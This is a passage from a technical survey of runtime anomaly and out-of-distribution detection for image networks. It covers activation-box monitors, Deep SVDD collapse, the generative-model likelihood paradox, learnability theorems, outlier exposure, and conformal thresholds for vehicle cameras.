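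Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which handle correlation directly by adding limits on the sum and difference of each pair of neurons to the limits of a box. In the example, the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of 0.45 in good data, so an octagon would reject (2, −2), where the difference is 4. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is 780 for 40 neurons. On digits, octagons at one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes at four layers took 2 seconds, caught more unfamiliar images and raised fewer false alarms.

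In their main tests, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. Checking an image against the boxes took less than a millisecond. Checking 10,000 digits took 2 seconds with boxes and 17 with on/off patterns, and the computer ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory storing patterns for a layer of 84 neurons. They also reported that boxes were faster to build, taking 8 seconds against 48 for the patterns, but the 8 seconds exclude clustering, which took another 159 seconds.

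### How small the boxes should be

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, looked for a way to choose the number of clusters. They divide the large box around all the data into a grid of equal cells and count the cells that the smaller boxes around each cluster touch. In their example, five points in two dimensions give a grid of 25 cells. The boxes around two clusters touch seven of them, a "clustering coverage" of 28%, so most of the large box is empty space that a checker with one box would accept.

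The method also builds boxes around the feature vectors of misclassified training images. A new image that lies in both kinds of box is labelled "uncertain". Many uncertain verdicts suggest that the boxes are too large or that the network does not separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones at that layer. The added boxes mean that the method is no longer purely one-class, and there are few images to build them from. The digit network misclassified only about 144 of its 60,000 training images, or about 14 per class.

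Wu and colleagues built 480 checkers for that network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve cluster settings, and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothes. False alarms were rare, but checkers with large boxes missed many of the clothes. Smaller boxes caught more, and the best setting varied by class. The output layer worked best for digits, but the fourth-from-last layer usually worked best for a network trained on clothes.

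### What the proofs cover

Testing whether a network's activations fall inside a box is exact and takes two comparisons per neuron. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the checker never rejects an image that helped to build its boxes. If the boxes have "converged", so that no further image of a known class could enlarge them, every alarm is correct. Nobody can confirm convergence from a finite set of images. Henzinger and colleagues imitated it by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes, which was bound to remove the false alarms on those images.

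For new images, counting gives a limit on the false alarm rate. Take n reference images and one new good image from the same source, with a single box around the reference images. At any one neuron, the new image is no more likely than the others to have the largest value, so it exceeds the stored maximum with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). The same applies to the minimum. For d neurons, the false alarm rate is therefore at most

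2d/(n + 1)

With 6,000 digits in a class and 40 neurons, this limit is 1.3%. The traffic sign collection has about 912 training images per class, and with 84 neurons the limit rises to 18%. Henzinger and colleagues found that the traffic signs had too few images per class, so they used fewer clusters there and enlarged the boxes by 10%. The limit assumes that the reference images are no different from new ones. But the network has usually been trained on the reference images, so its activations may vary less on them than on new images, and the real rate can be higher than the limit.

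Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, found this problem on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in daylight could set off false alarms on as many as 1% of the images. Adding validation data to the stored set did not solve the problem, so Cheng replaced each reference image with a neighbourhood of images, in which every pixel may change by up to Δ, and calculated the range of values each monitored neuron could take across that neighbourhood.

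The calculation passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2a − b) outputs 0.7 when a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. If both inputs can change by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The smallest possible output is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the box must contain the whole range from 0.4 to 1.0. For on/off patterns, a neuron whose range includes both on and off counts as "don't care", and the store accepts either value.

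The checker therefore provably raises no alarm on any image within Δ of a reference image. On the race track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 30 images a second, that would mean one false alarm every 27 seconds instead of every 5. Cheng reported that the checker still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gave no detection rates.

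The ranges are often wider than necessary because the calculation treats a neuron's inputs as if they varied independently. If two inputs always rise and fall together, their difference never changes, but the calculated range for it still grows. Boxes that are too wide accept too many inputs, and some of the checkers Cheng tried had no false alarms but raised hardly any alarms. The guarantee can also help an attacker, because the checker will always accept a reference image altered by no more than Δ per pixel, even if the network now misclassifies it.

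None of these proofs shows that the network handles an accepted image correctly. Henzinger and colleagues note that a point inside the boxes may belong to any class, although a point outside them is certainly different from the recorded data. An in-distribution error can produce the same activations as a correct prediction, and an attacker can search for an image whose activations land inside a box.

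### Learning from human labels

A fixed box becomes outdated when new kinds of objects turn up regularly. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, let the checker ask a person. They replaced the yes-or-no test with an anomaly score. For a feature vector p and a cluster with centre c, the score is

s(p) = max |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ

where the maximum runs over all neurons and rᵢ is half the width of the cluster's box at neuron i. If a class has several clusters, the lowest score counts. A score of 1 lies on the edge of a box centred on c, and the threshold starts there.

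Before scoring, they usually use principal component analysis to rotate the axes to fit the data. In the two-feature example, the new axes are the two diagonals. A box that reaches three standard deviations in each direction gives (2, 2) a score of 0.68 and (2, −2) 3.0, so a single box can separate them. Leaving out the rotation made the checker less precise on digits.

Each alarm goes to a person, who supplies the correct label. If the network was right and fewer than 90% of recent alarms have been correct, the checker raises the threshold for that class towards the score of the wrongly rejected image. If the network was wrong because the object belongs to a new class, the image goes into a collection. Once the collection is large enough, a copy of the network learns the new class and gets a new checker.

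Lukina and colleagues started with networks trained on about half the classes in each collection and limited how many questions the person could be asked. The table gives the share of alarms that were correct.

| Collection | Adaptive score | Fixed boxes | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
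| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The adaptive score did best on four of the five datasets, and plain softmax beat the fixed boxes on three. These figures leave out the unfamiliar images that a checker accepted. A checker that raises fewer alarms collects fewer examples of new classes. On EMNIST, the network copy monitored by the adaptive score learned only 42 of the 47 classes, while the other two copies learned all 47.

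The method depends on a person answering at once, which is unrealistic in a moving car. Updating is also slow. On CIFAR-10, rebuilding the checker took 41 minutes on average. The updated network classified only 54% of the test images correctly, compared with 79% for a network trained on all ten classes from the start. A fleet operator could perhaps make such updates between journeys.

### Boxes for object detectors

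The networks in most of these tests give one label to a whole image. But an object detector finds several objects, draws a rectangle around each and names its class. A street scene can contain five familiar cars and one unfamiliar animal, so the checker has to assess each detection separately.

*BAM* (2024), short for box abstraction monitors, does this with Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. Its boxes enclose the feature vectors of individual objects, taken from the detector's fully connected layers, and many small boxes can follow an irregular boundary. Competing methods often require engineers to change the detector's design and training. One of these, VOS, trains the detector with artificial outliers and was the main comparison. Schotschneider and colleagues describe BAM's results on two driving-image datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, as strong. Using 7,000 boxes increased the running time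 from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds.

Other researchers record regularities outside the network's layers. In *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*, Yan, Li and colleagues derive these regularities from the training data's labels and from sequences over time, and filter out detections that break them. Work on boxes continued in 2026 with *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* and a test on a runway detector.

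Researchers next turned to YOLO, a family of fast detectors that divide the image into a grid and propose objects for each cell. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues had expected their patterns to carry over to it directly, and the BAM paper sketched how its boxes might be applied to it. But He, Wu and colleagues found in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (2025) that YOLO detectors and the filters added to them often score poorly on existing tests for unfamiliar objects.

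The tests are partly at fault. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) reports that up to 13% of the objects in the supposedly unfamiliar test sets belong to classes the detector was trained on. If a checker accepted 95% of familiar objects and rejected every unfamiliar one, its FPR95 should be zero. On a test set with 13% of its objects mislabelled in this way, it would accept 95% of those objects, and its FPR95 would be about 12%. A checker could get a lower figure on that set only by rejecting more familiar objects.

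## Why good data alone leaves the question open, 2018 to 2023

Most of the checkers described so far take their features from a network that engineers trained for another task, such as classifying photographs. That training doesn't reward features that separate good images from anomalies. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) trained a network specifically for one-class classification, using only good images. Their method, Deep SVDD, keeps the sphere of support vector data description but replaces the fixed kernel with a network that learns its own features. Over the next few years, other researchers questioned whether a network can learn what to look for from good images alone.

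### Pulling good images towards a point

Write f(x; W) for the network's output on image x when its weights are W, and c for a fixed centre. The simpler version of Deep SVDD solves

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖²

The first term is the average squared distance of the n good images from the centre c. The second keeps the weights small, and λ sets its importance. After training, the anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from c. To map many different stop signs to one point, the network has to respond to what they share and ignore their differences. Ruff and colleagues expected images without those shared features to land further from c.

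A second version also learns a radius R and tolerates some bad images in the reference data:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖f(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

If m images lie outside the sphere, the terms that contain R add up to (1 − m/νn)R², so a smaller radius lowers the total as long as m is less than νn. At most νn images therefore end up outside, as in the older methods. The finished checker stores no reference images and scores an input in one pass through the network.

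### Collapse

Both objectives have a perfect but useless solution. If the network outputs c for every image, the average distance to c is zero, and a stop sign, a cow and random static all get an anomaly score of 0. Ruff and colleagues called this hypersphere collapse and showed how easily training can lead to it.

The centre cannot be learned along with the weights, because training could then set every weight to zero, which makes every output zero, and move the centre there. A fixed centre must not be at zero for the same reason.

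Bias terms are another danger. Most networks add a learned constant, the bias, to each weighted sum. If the output is wx + b and the centre is 3, then w = 0 and b = 3 put every image on the centre.

Some activation functions let the network produce such a constant itself. The sigmoid, for example, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a feature is 0.2 in one image and 0.9 in another, a weight of 100 pushes both outputs so close to 1 that they agree to eight decimal places. The next layer can use this output as a bias.

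Ruff and colleagues therefore removed all bias terms and used a variant of ReLU, whose output has no upper limit. They started from the encoder weights of a trained autoencoder, ran the training images through the network once, and fixed the centre at the average output.

These precautions prevent the simplest ways for the network to collapse to a constant output, but *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that Deep SVDD can still collapse under certain conditions. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as one of the method's main deficiencies, and adds that the centre and radius are set by rules of thumb, so they are not the best solution.

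A partial collapse is harder to notice than a complete one, which gives all images the same score. If every reference stop sign is red, a network that ignores colour can fit the reference data as well as one that uses it, but it will score a blue stop sign as normal. The objective has no term for anomalies, so training does not favour the network that would flag the blue sign.

### A win on digits and a tie on photographs

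To test the method, Ruff and colleagues treated each class of a collection in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. They also trained it on 780 German stop signs and tested it on 270 normal signs and 20 manipulated ones. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the ten classes for the first two collections. The kernel density estimate is the average of a Gaussian kernel over all the reference images.

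| Method | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | Manipulated stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.913 | 0.648 | 0.675 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.869 | 0.649 | 0.605 |
| Autoencoder | 0.897 | 0.594 | 0.791 |
| Deep SVDD with a learned radius | 0.935 | 0.633 | 0.778 |
| Deep SVDD, simpler version | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.803 |

Deep SVDD was clearly best on digits, but on CIFAR-10, training a network for one-class classification was no better on average than using two much older methods, a support vector machine and a density estimate, on compressed pixels. The support vector machine had a small unfair advantage because Ruff and colleagues set its kernel constant using labelled test images, but the density estimate did just as well without this advantage. With birds as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 0.508, about the same as guessing. The density estimate did best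 on deer, frogs and trucks, whose photographs tend to share an overall layout or colour. Most truck pictures, for example, have a street below and sky above.

The stop-sign result is weak evidence because Deep SVDD led the autoencoder by 0.012, while each method's result varied by about 0.03 between training runs. The attacker also did not know about the checker. Deep SVDD did respond to some real irregularities, since the other signs it scored as most anomalous were photographed from odd angles or badly cropped.

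### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihood

Bishop had advised estimating p(x), the density of good data around an input. By 2018, deep generative models could do this for images and also generate convincing new ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether the densities from these models could be used to detect unfamiliar images.

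Their main model was Glow, a type of model called a flow. A flow converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers g(x) through reversible steps, and training makes these lists resemble samples from a Gaussian. The density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log density of the converted image. The second measures how much g stretches the space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues expressed the result in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

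| Training data | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

The model gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood in both cases. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the density of a house-number image was higher by a factor of roughly 2³³⁰⁰. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images could not explain the gap. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

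Likelihood works well for many other pairs of datasets. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) gives results for a variational autoencoder trained on images of clothes. The model's likelihood separated clothes from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998 and from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.000. For digits, however, the AUROC was 0.165, far worse than chance.

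### The densest point is not a typical one

In a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, an anomaly can have a higher density than any good example. Suppose each good example is a list of 1,000 independent numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre, where all 1,000 numbers are 0.

Almost no samples from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions fall near its centre, where the density is highest. The squared distance from the centre, r², is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A typical sample is therefore about 31.6 from the centre, and the density at that distance is lower than at the centre by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. The chance of drawing a sample closer than 25 is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

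This is because there is so little space near the centre. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r⁹⁹⁹. Multiplying this by the density gives r⁹⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2), which peaks at r = √999, or about 31.6.

If the numbers are pixel brightnesses relative to medium grey, a typical sample looks like static and the densest point is a plain grey image. A checker that rejects only low densities would give this image the best possible score, even if it came from a broken camera. A checker based on the Mahalanobis distance would do the same, because the grey image is at the centre, where the distance is 0.

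House numbers may be a milder case of the same effect. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the means and variances of the two collections, together with the shape of the model's density, can explain the difference in likelihood. Images with a similar average to the training images but less pixel variation lie closer to the center, where the density is highest.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between the densest region and the "typical set", where nearly all samples fall. An obvious remedy is to reject unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. In the Gaussian example, accepting r² between 912 and 1,088 keeps about 95% of good samples and rejects the grey image.

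In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) thought this explanation implausible. They argued that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number, so the density of such an image under that distribution should be zero, and a model that assigns it a high density is wrong.

A tiny error can make a model assign a higher probability to images that never occur than to good ones. Suppose there are a million possible good images, all equally likely, and 100 images of house numbers that never occur. A perfect model gives each good image a probability of 10⁻⁶. If a trained model moves slightly more than 0.01% of the total probability equally to the house numbers, each of them becomes more likely than any good image. The model would still generate a good image about 9,999 times out of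 10,000, so neither its samples nor its average likelihood would reveal the problem.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, give a plausible explanation for such errors. They found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and much of what the flows learn applies to any photograph.

### Density depends on the coordinates

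*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that even a density model with no error can fail to detect anomalies, because a density depends on how the data is represented.

Suppose that a sensor reading x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no reading is more anomalous than any other. Now suppose that the sensor's software stores y = x² instead. The change of variables divides the density by the slope of the new scale, which is 2x:

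p(y) = 1/(2x) = 1/(2√y)

If a reading x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the software stores x², the stored value has a density of 5 when x = 0.1 and 0.56 when x = 0.9. A checker that rejects the least dense 5% of the data will then reject every x above 0.95. If the software stores √x instead, the density becomes 2√x, and the same rule rejects every x below 0.05. Yet x, x² and √x contain the same information, since each can be converted into the others. Cameras apply similar curves when they turn light into pixel values, usually for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection.

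Le Lan and Dinh proved that, under mild conditions, some reversible change of coordinates will give every point whatever density one chooses. Rejecting unusually high densities as well as low ones does not help, because in some coordinates the density is the same everywhere. Even if the data must follow a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, a change of coordinates can still swap the densities of a good point and an anomaly.

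They also doubted that unfamiliar images have a true density of zero, since even the slightest Gaussian noise in good images gives every possible image a density above zero. Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis assumes instead that good images and anomalies never overlap. In that case, a perfect model gives every anomaly a density of zero in any coordinates, and the paradox disappears. Nobody can test this assumption on a finite collection of images.

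### The hidden background

Le Lan and Dinh recommended comparing two densities, one for good data and one for anomalies. A change of coordinates divides both by the same slope, so their ratio stays the same. In the sensor example, a checker that uses the density of y in effect compares good data with anomalies spread evenly over y. In terms of x, those anomalies have a density of 2x, so they are most common near 1, which is why the checker rejects readings there.

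Ingo Steinwart, Don Hush and Clint Scovel had worked out the general connection in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005). Let p be the density of good data and b the density of some background distribution. Suppose that a one-class checker should accept the region where p(x)/b(x) is greater than a level ρ. Now mix good examples with background examples so that the good ones make up a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the total, and look for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes. It labels x "good" when

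p(x) / (1 + ρ) > ρ b(x) / (1 + ρ)

This simplifies to p(x)/b(x) > ρ, which defines the region the checker is meant to find. With ρ = 0.25, the mixture is 80% good data and 20% background. Fitting this kind of boundary around good data is therefore equivalent to classifying good data against an assumed background of anomalies. Using a plain density threshold amounts to assuming that this background is uniform.

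A uniform background is reasonable for two sensor readings but strange for photographs. Almost every image with uniformly random pixels looks like static, so a network trained against this background mostly learns to tell photographs from static. It can do that without learning how an empty road differs from one with an unfamiliar animal on it.

### What the theorems require

Anomaly detection requires some assumption about the anomalies. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any anomaly score computed from one input at a time, there are anomalies that the score separates from good data no better than chance. The proof requires only that different inputs can share a score.

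Their example uses good data from a two-dimensional Gaussian, scored by its true density. Moving every sample onto the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal, without changing its distance from the centre, produces data that is obviously different because it all lies on a line. But the density depends only on the distance from the centre, so both datasets have exactly the same distribution of scores and the AUROC is 0.5. A different score could detect this line but would miss some other change in the data.

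The same trade-off appears in practice. For the model trained on clothes, a correction for image complexity raised the AUROC on digits from 0.165 to 0.932, but lowered it from 1.000 to 0.508 on scenes and from 1.000 to 0.490 on noise.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* what a checker can learn as it gets more good data. They call the problem learnable if some training method's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for the chosen family of checkers. The same method must do this at a guaranteed rate for every allowed combination of good data and anomalies.

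If every combination of good data and anomalies is allowed, no family of classifiers that offers a real choice of decisions can learn the problem. One cause is that good data and anomalies can overlap. A classifier will sometimes be wrong about an input that could be either, and good data alone doesn't show how often.

Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, the problem is learnable for checkers built from standard fully connected networks, given a suitable network, only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a checker could memorise every good one and reject everything else. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the theorem is not reassuring in practice.

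A gap between good data and anomalies helps much more. If every anomaly is further than some known distance τ from all good data, a checker can accept any input within τ of a reference image. It will never accept an anomaly, and it will raise fewer false alarms as the reference images cover more of the good data. Fang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour checkers can succeed in this setting, provided the inputs stay within a bounded region. Whether checkers can learn to detect anomalies that closely resemble good data remained open.

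Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached somewhat more hopeful conclusions by also considering a weaker guarantee. The usual guarantee fixes in advance how much good data is enough for all allowed cases. The weaker one is only that training will eventually stop with a good checker. A gap of known size between the two groups is enough for the weaker guarantee, and for the usual one if the good data also lies within a region of known size. The same is true without a gap if the groups do not overlap and the density of either is sufficiently smooth. But the absence of overlap alone is not enough even for the weaker guarantee, a result that disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

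Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks happen to have such helpful properties. An engineer still cannot verify that these properties hold for anomalies nobody has seen. The amount of data needed is also a problem, because dividing each of 384 features into ten intervals gives 10³⁸⁴ cells. Samples can fill in the region of good data only if real feature vectors occupy a tiny part of that space.

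### Showing the network some anomalies

If a checker must assume something about anomalies, engineers can supply examples instead of leaving the assumption hidden. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich did this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, first released in 2018. They trained a classifier on its usual labelled images and also on a large collection of unrelated ones, for which it should give all classes the same probability. For an unrelated image x′ and K classes, the training loss gains the term

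−(λ/K) Σ log P(c | x′)

where the sum runs over the classes and λ sets the term's weight. With ten classes and λ = 1, the term is 2.30 if every class gets 10%. It rises to 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence on unrelated images, which makes softmax confidence a better anomaly score. The hope is that the effect carries over to anomalies outside the training collection.

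Training on example anomalies can also fix generative models. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to assign low density to unfamiliar images removed the paradox for those images, while good images kept a high likelihood. So the models were capable of a better solution, but training on good data alone had not produced it.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, who had introduced Deep SVDD, then asked how many anomalies are needed. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), they used a benchmark that treats one class of ImageNet photographs at a time as normal. An ordinary classifier trained to tell the normal class from 64 random photographs beat the best deep anomaly detectors of the time. Like most of the field, they had expected that so few examples could not represent everything outside the normal class. They attributed the result to images having structure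 at many scales, which makes each example anomaly unusually informative.

The benchmark favours this approach because its test anomalies are photographs of other everyday things, which random photographs represent reasonably well. A runway camera's next anomaly might be ice on the lens or a laser pointed at the aircraft, and 64 random photographs may have little in common with either.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of good images and chosen anomalies compares p(x), the density of good images, with b(x), as in Steinwart and colleagues' ratio, but b is now the density of the chosen anomalies. If ice on the lens produces an image where p is tiny but still 100 times b, the ideal classifier wrongly calls it good with 99% confidence, just as an ordinary classifier can assign high confidence to an input unlike any of its classes.

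*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduces Deep SAD, which trains on known anomalies as well as good images. Good images resemble one another, but anomalies need not, so Deep SAD pulls good images towards a centre, as Deep SVDD does, and pushes known anomalies away without trying to group them. For each known anomaly, the objective includes the inverse of its squared distance from the centre. This term would become infinite if the network mapped every image to the centre, so known anomalies also guard against complete collapse. An unforeseen anomaly may still land far from the centre, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

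One-class training has improved too. Hayashi and colleagues describe methods that apply geometric transformations, such as rotations, to good images and train a network to recognise which one was used. The network should make more mistakes on unfamiliar images, and it cannot solve the task with a constant output. Other methods generate artificial anomalies from noise or with a generative model. Hayashi and colleagues object that good data doesn't show what anomalies should look like, so the artificial ones may not resemble real ones.

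In their 2024 review, Hayashi and colleagues also looked at the leading results for CIFAR-10 with one normal class. The top nine algorithms all used outlier exposure or features from networks trained on many labelled classes, so none was a one-class method. Hayashi and colleagues want such methods removed from the comparison because they have learned from more than one class. That is fair when comparing learning methods, but an engineer choosing a checker needs to know which one catches the most failures, whatever its training data.

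Checkers built in 2026 still depend on such assumptions. Yousefi and Debroy's checker works without collected failures, but its background of anomalies consists only of artificial disturbances its designers chose.

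## Turning scores into alarms on vehicles and robots, 2019 to 2026

To turn a checker's score into a decision for a car, engineers have to choose a threshold, often from normal images alone. The checker then applies that threshold many times a second for hours. Most of the tests described so far avoid both problems because they report AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, and use separate photographs with no order in time.

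### Quantiles and fitted curves

The simplest threshold, described earlier, is a quantile of the scores of held-out good images. A few thousand images are enough to set it for a false alarm rate of 1%. For a rate of one in 100,000, the threshold would have to lie above nearly every score in the set, and its position would depend on one or two odd images.

A fitted curve can fill in the missing tail. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted a Gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to an autoencoder's reconstruction errors on normal driving. Its density at score s is

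f(s) = β^α s^(α−1) exp(−βs) / Γ(α)

where α sets the shape, β sets the scale and Γ(α) makes the total probability 1. On one dataset the best fit was α = 15 and β = 392, which gives an average error of 15/392 = 0.038. The curve puts 5% of normal errors above 0.056, 1% above 0.065 and one in 100,000 above roughly 0.096. The last figure is an extrapolation, and there may be no data that far out to check it.

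### The conformal guarantee

Conformal methods need no assumption about the shape of the scores. Engineers set aside n good images, the calibration set, and compare each new image's score s with theirs. In the notation used here, where a higher score is stranger, the p-value that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

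The checker raises an alarm if p is at most some level t, such as 1%.

This limits false alarms if the n + 1 scores are exchangeable when the new image is good, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so p takes each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), ..., 1 with the same probability, and the chance that p is at most t is at most t. Ties can only raise p, so the bound still holds. With 999 calibration images and t = 1%, the alarm sounds when no more than nine of them score at least as high as the new image, which has a 1% chance of happening for a good image if there are no ties.

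The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed anomalies. Its proof does not depend on how good the score is, so even a useless checker that assigned scores at random would have the same guarantee.

With n calibration images, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 images, and a rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999.

Bates and colleagues point out that the 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but a company has only one. With 999 images, the finished checker's true false alarm rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and it stays the same for as long as the company uses that set. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, say 95%, but the extra caution sometimes makes the checker miss more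 anomalies.

### Drift and video

Exchangeability fails when conditions change after calibration. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) list causes such as a camera mount that wears and starts to vibrate, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and training data that left out scenes too dangerous or expensive to collect.

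A small drift in the scores can raise the false alarm rate sharply. Suppose that good scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. If wear on the camera raises every score by 0.5, the rate becomes 3.4%. If it raises them by 1, the rate becomes 9.2%, even if the network still handles every image correctly.

Engineers can recalibrate, or let the system adjust the threshold as new data arrives, as in adaptive conformal inference, introduced in 2021. But adjusting it safely requires someone to determine which alarms were false. If the system just moves the threshold to keep alarms at 1% of images, images from a lens that stays dirty will gradually count as normal.

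Video frames are not exchangeable, even when the data distribution is stable, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ten thousand calibration frames from ten drives may carry little more information than ten independent examples. False alarms also cluster. A 1% false alarm rate might mean one isolated alarm every hundred frames, or an alarm that stays on throughout one drive in a hundred.

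### Does it help to know the threat?

Engineers could also tune the threshold on examples of what they expect to go wrong. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tried this with 24 checkers, one for each combination of three collections of small photographs, two networks and four scores. The scores were softmax confidence, Lee and colleagues' distance, Henzinger and colleagues' boxes, and "energy", the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. They tested each checker against nine threats: three collections with new classes, three distortions such as blur, and three attacks.

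For each threat, Dang and colleagues tuned the threshold in four ways: on ordinary test images alone, with examples of that threat added, with examples of the other eight threats added, and with examples of all nine added. One of their tuning goals was the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted.

Ordinary images plus the known threat gave the best thresholds, and adding a mixture of other threats did not help. For a team that cannot predict the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using ordinary images alone, with the g-mean as the goal. Their worked example uses Lee and colleagues' distance on CIFAR-10, with a simple attack as the threat.

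| Images used for tuning | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary images and the attack | 88% | 29% |
| Ordinary images and eight other threats | 61% | 16% |

The AUROC is 0.848 in all three rows because only the threshold differs. The other threats spread the scores of correct predictions so widely that tuning set the threshold too high.

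"Ordinary images" here include some that the network got wrong, labelled as errors, so even this option uses more than good data. Dang and colleagues also tried the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions. This rule rejected fewer correct predictions but had a worse g-mean because it caught fewer errors. Whether catching errors or keeping correct predictions matters more depends on how common errors are, which the g-mean doesn't account for. With a camera taking 30 images a second, the threshold in the table's first row would reject nearly ten correct predictions every second.

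### When hazards are rare

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a camera. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a 1% rate means 1,080 false alarms an hour.

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is hazardous, and the checker catches 95% of hazardous frames but also rejects 1% of the rest. Ten million frames, or about 93 hours of driving, would contain 100 hazardous frames. The checker would catch 95 of them and raise 99,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Catching all 100 hazardous frames would barely change that ratio. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one frame in 105,000, or roughly one false alarm an hour.

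Statisticians call the expected share of alarms that are false the false discovery rate, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) devotes a section to controlling it in outlier detection. The standard tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts m p-values and compares the k-th smallest with kα/m, where α is the highest acceptable rate. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. But to flag a single frame in an hour of video (108,000 frames) with α = 10%, it needs a p-value of at most 0.1/108,000, which requires more than a million calibration images. It also needs the p-values for the whole hour before it can flag any frame, which is too late for a car.

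### Pooling frames

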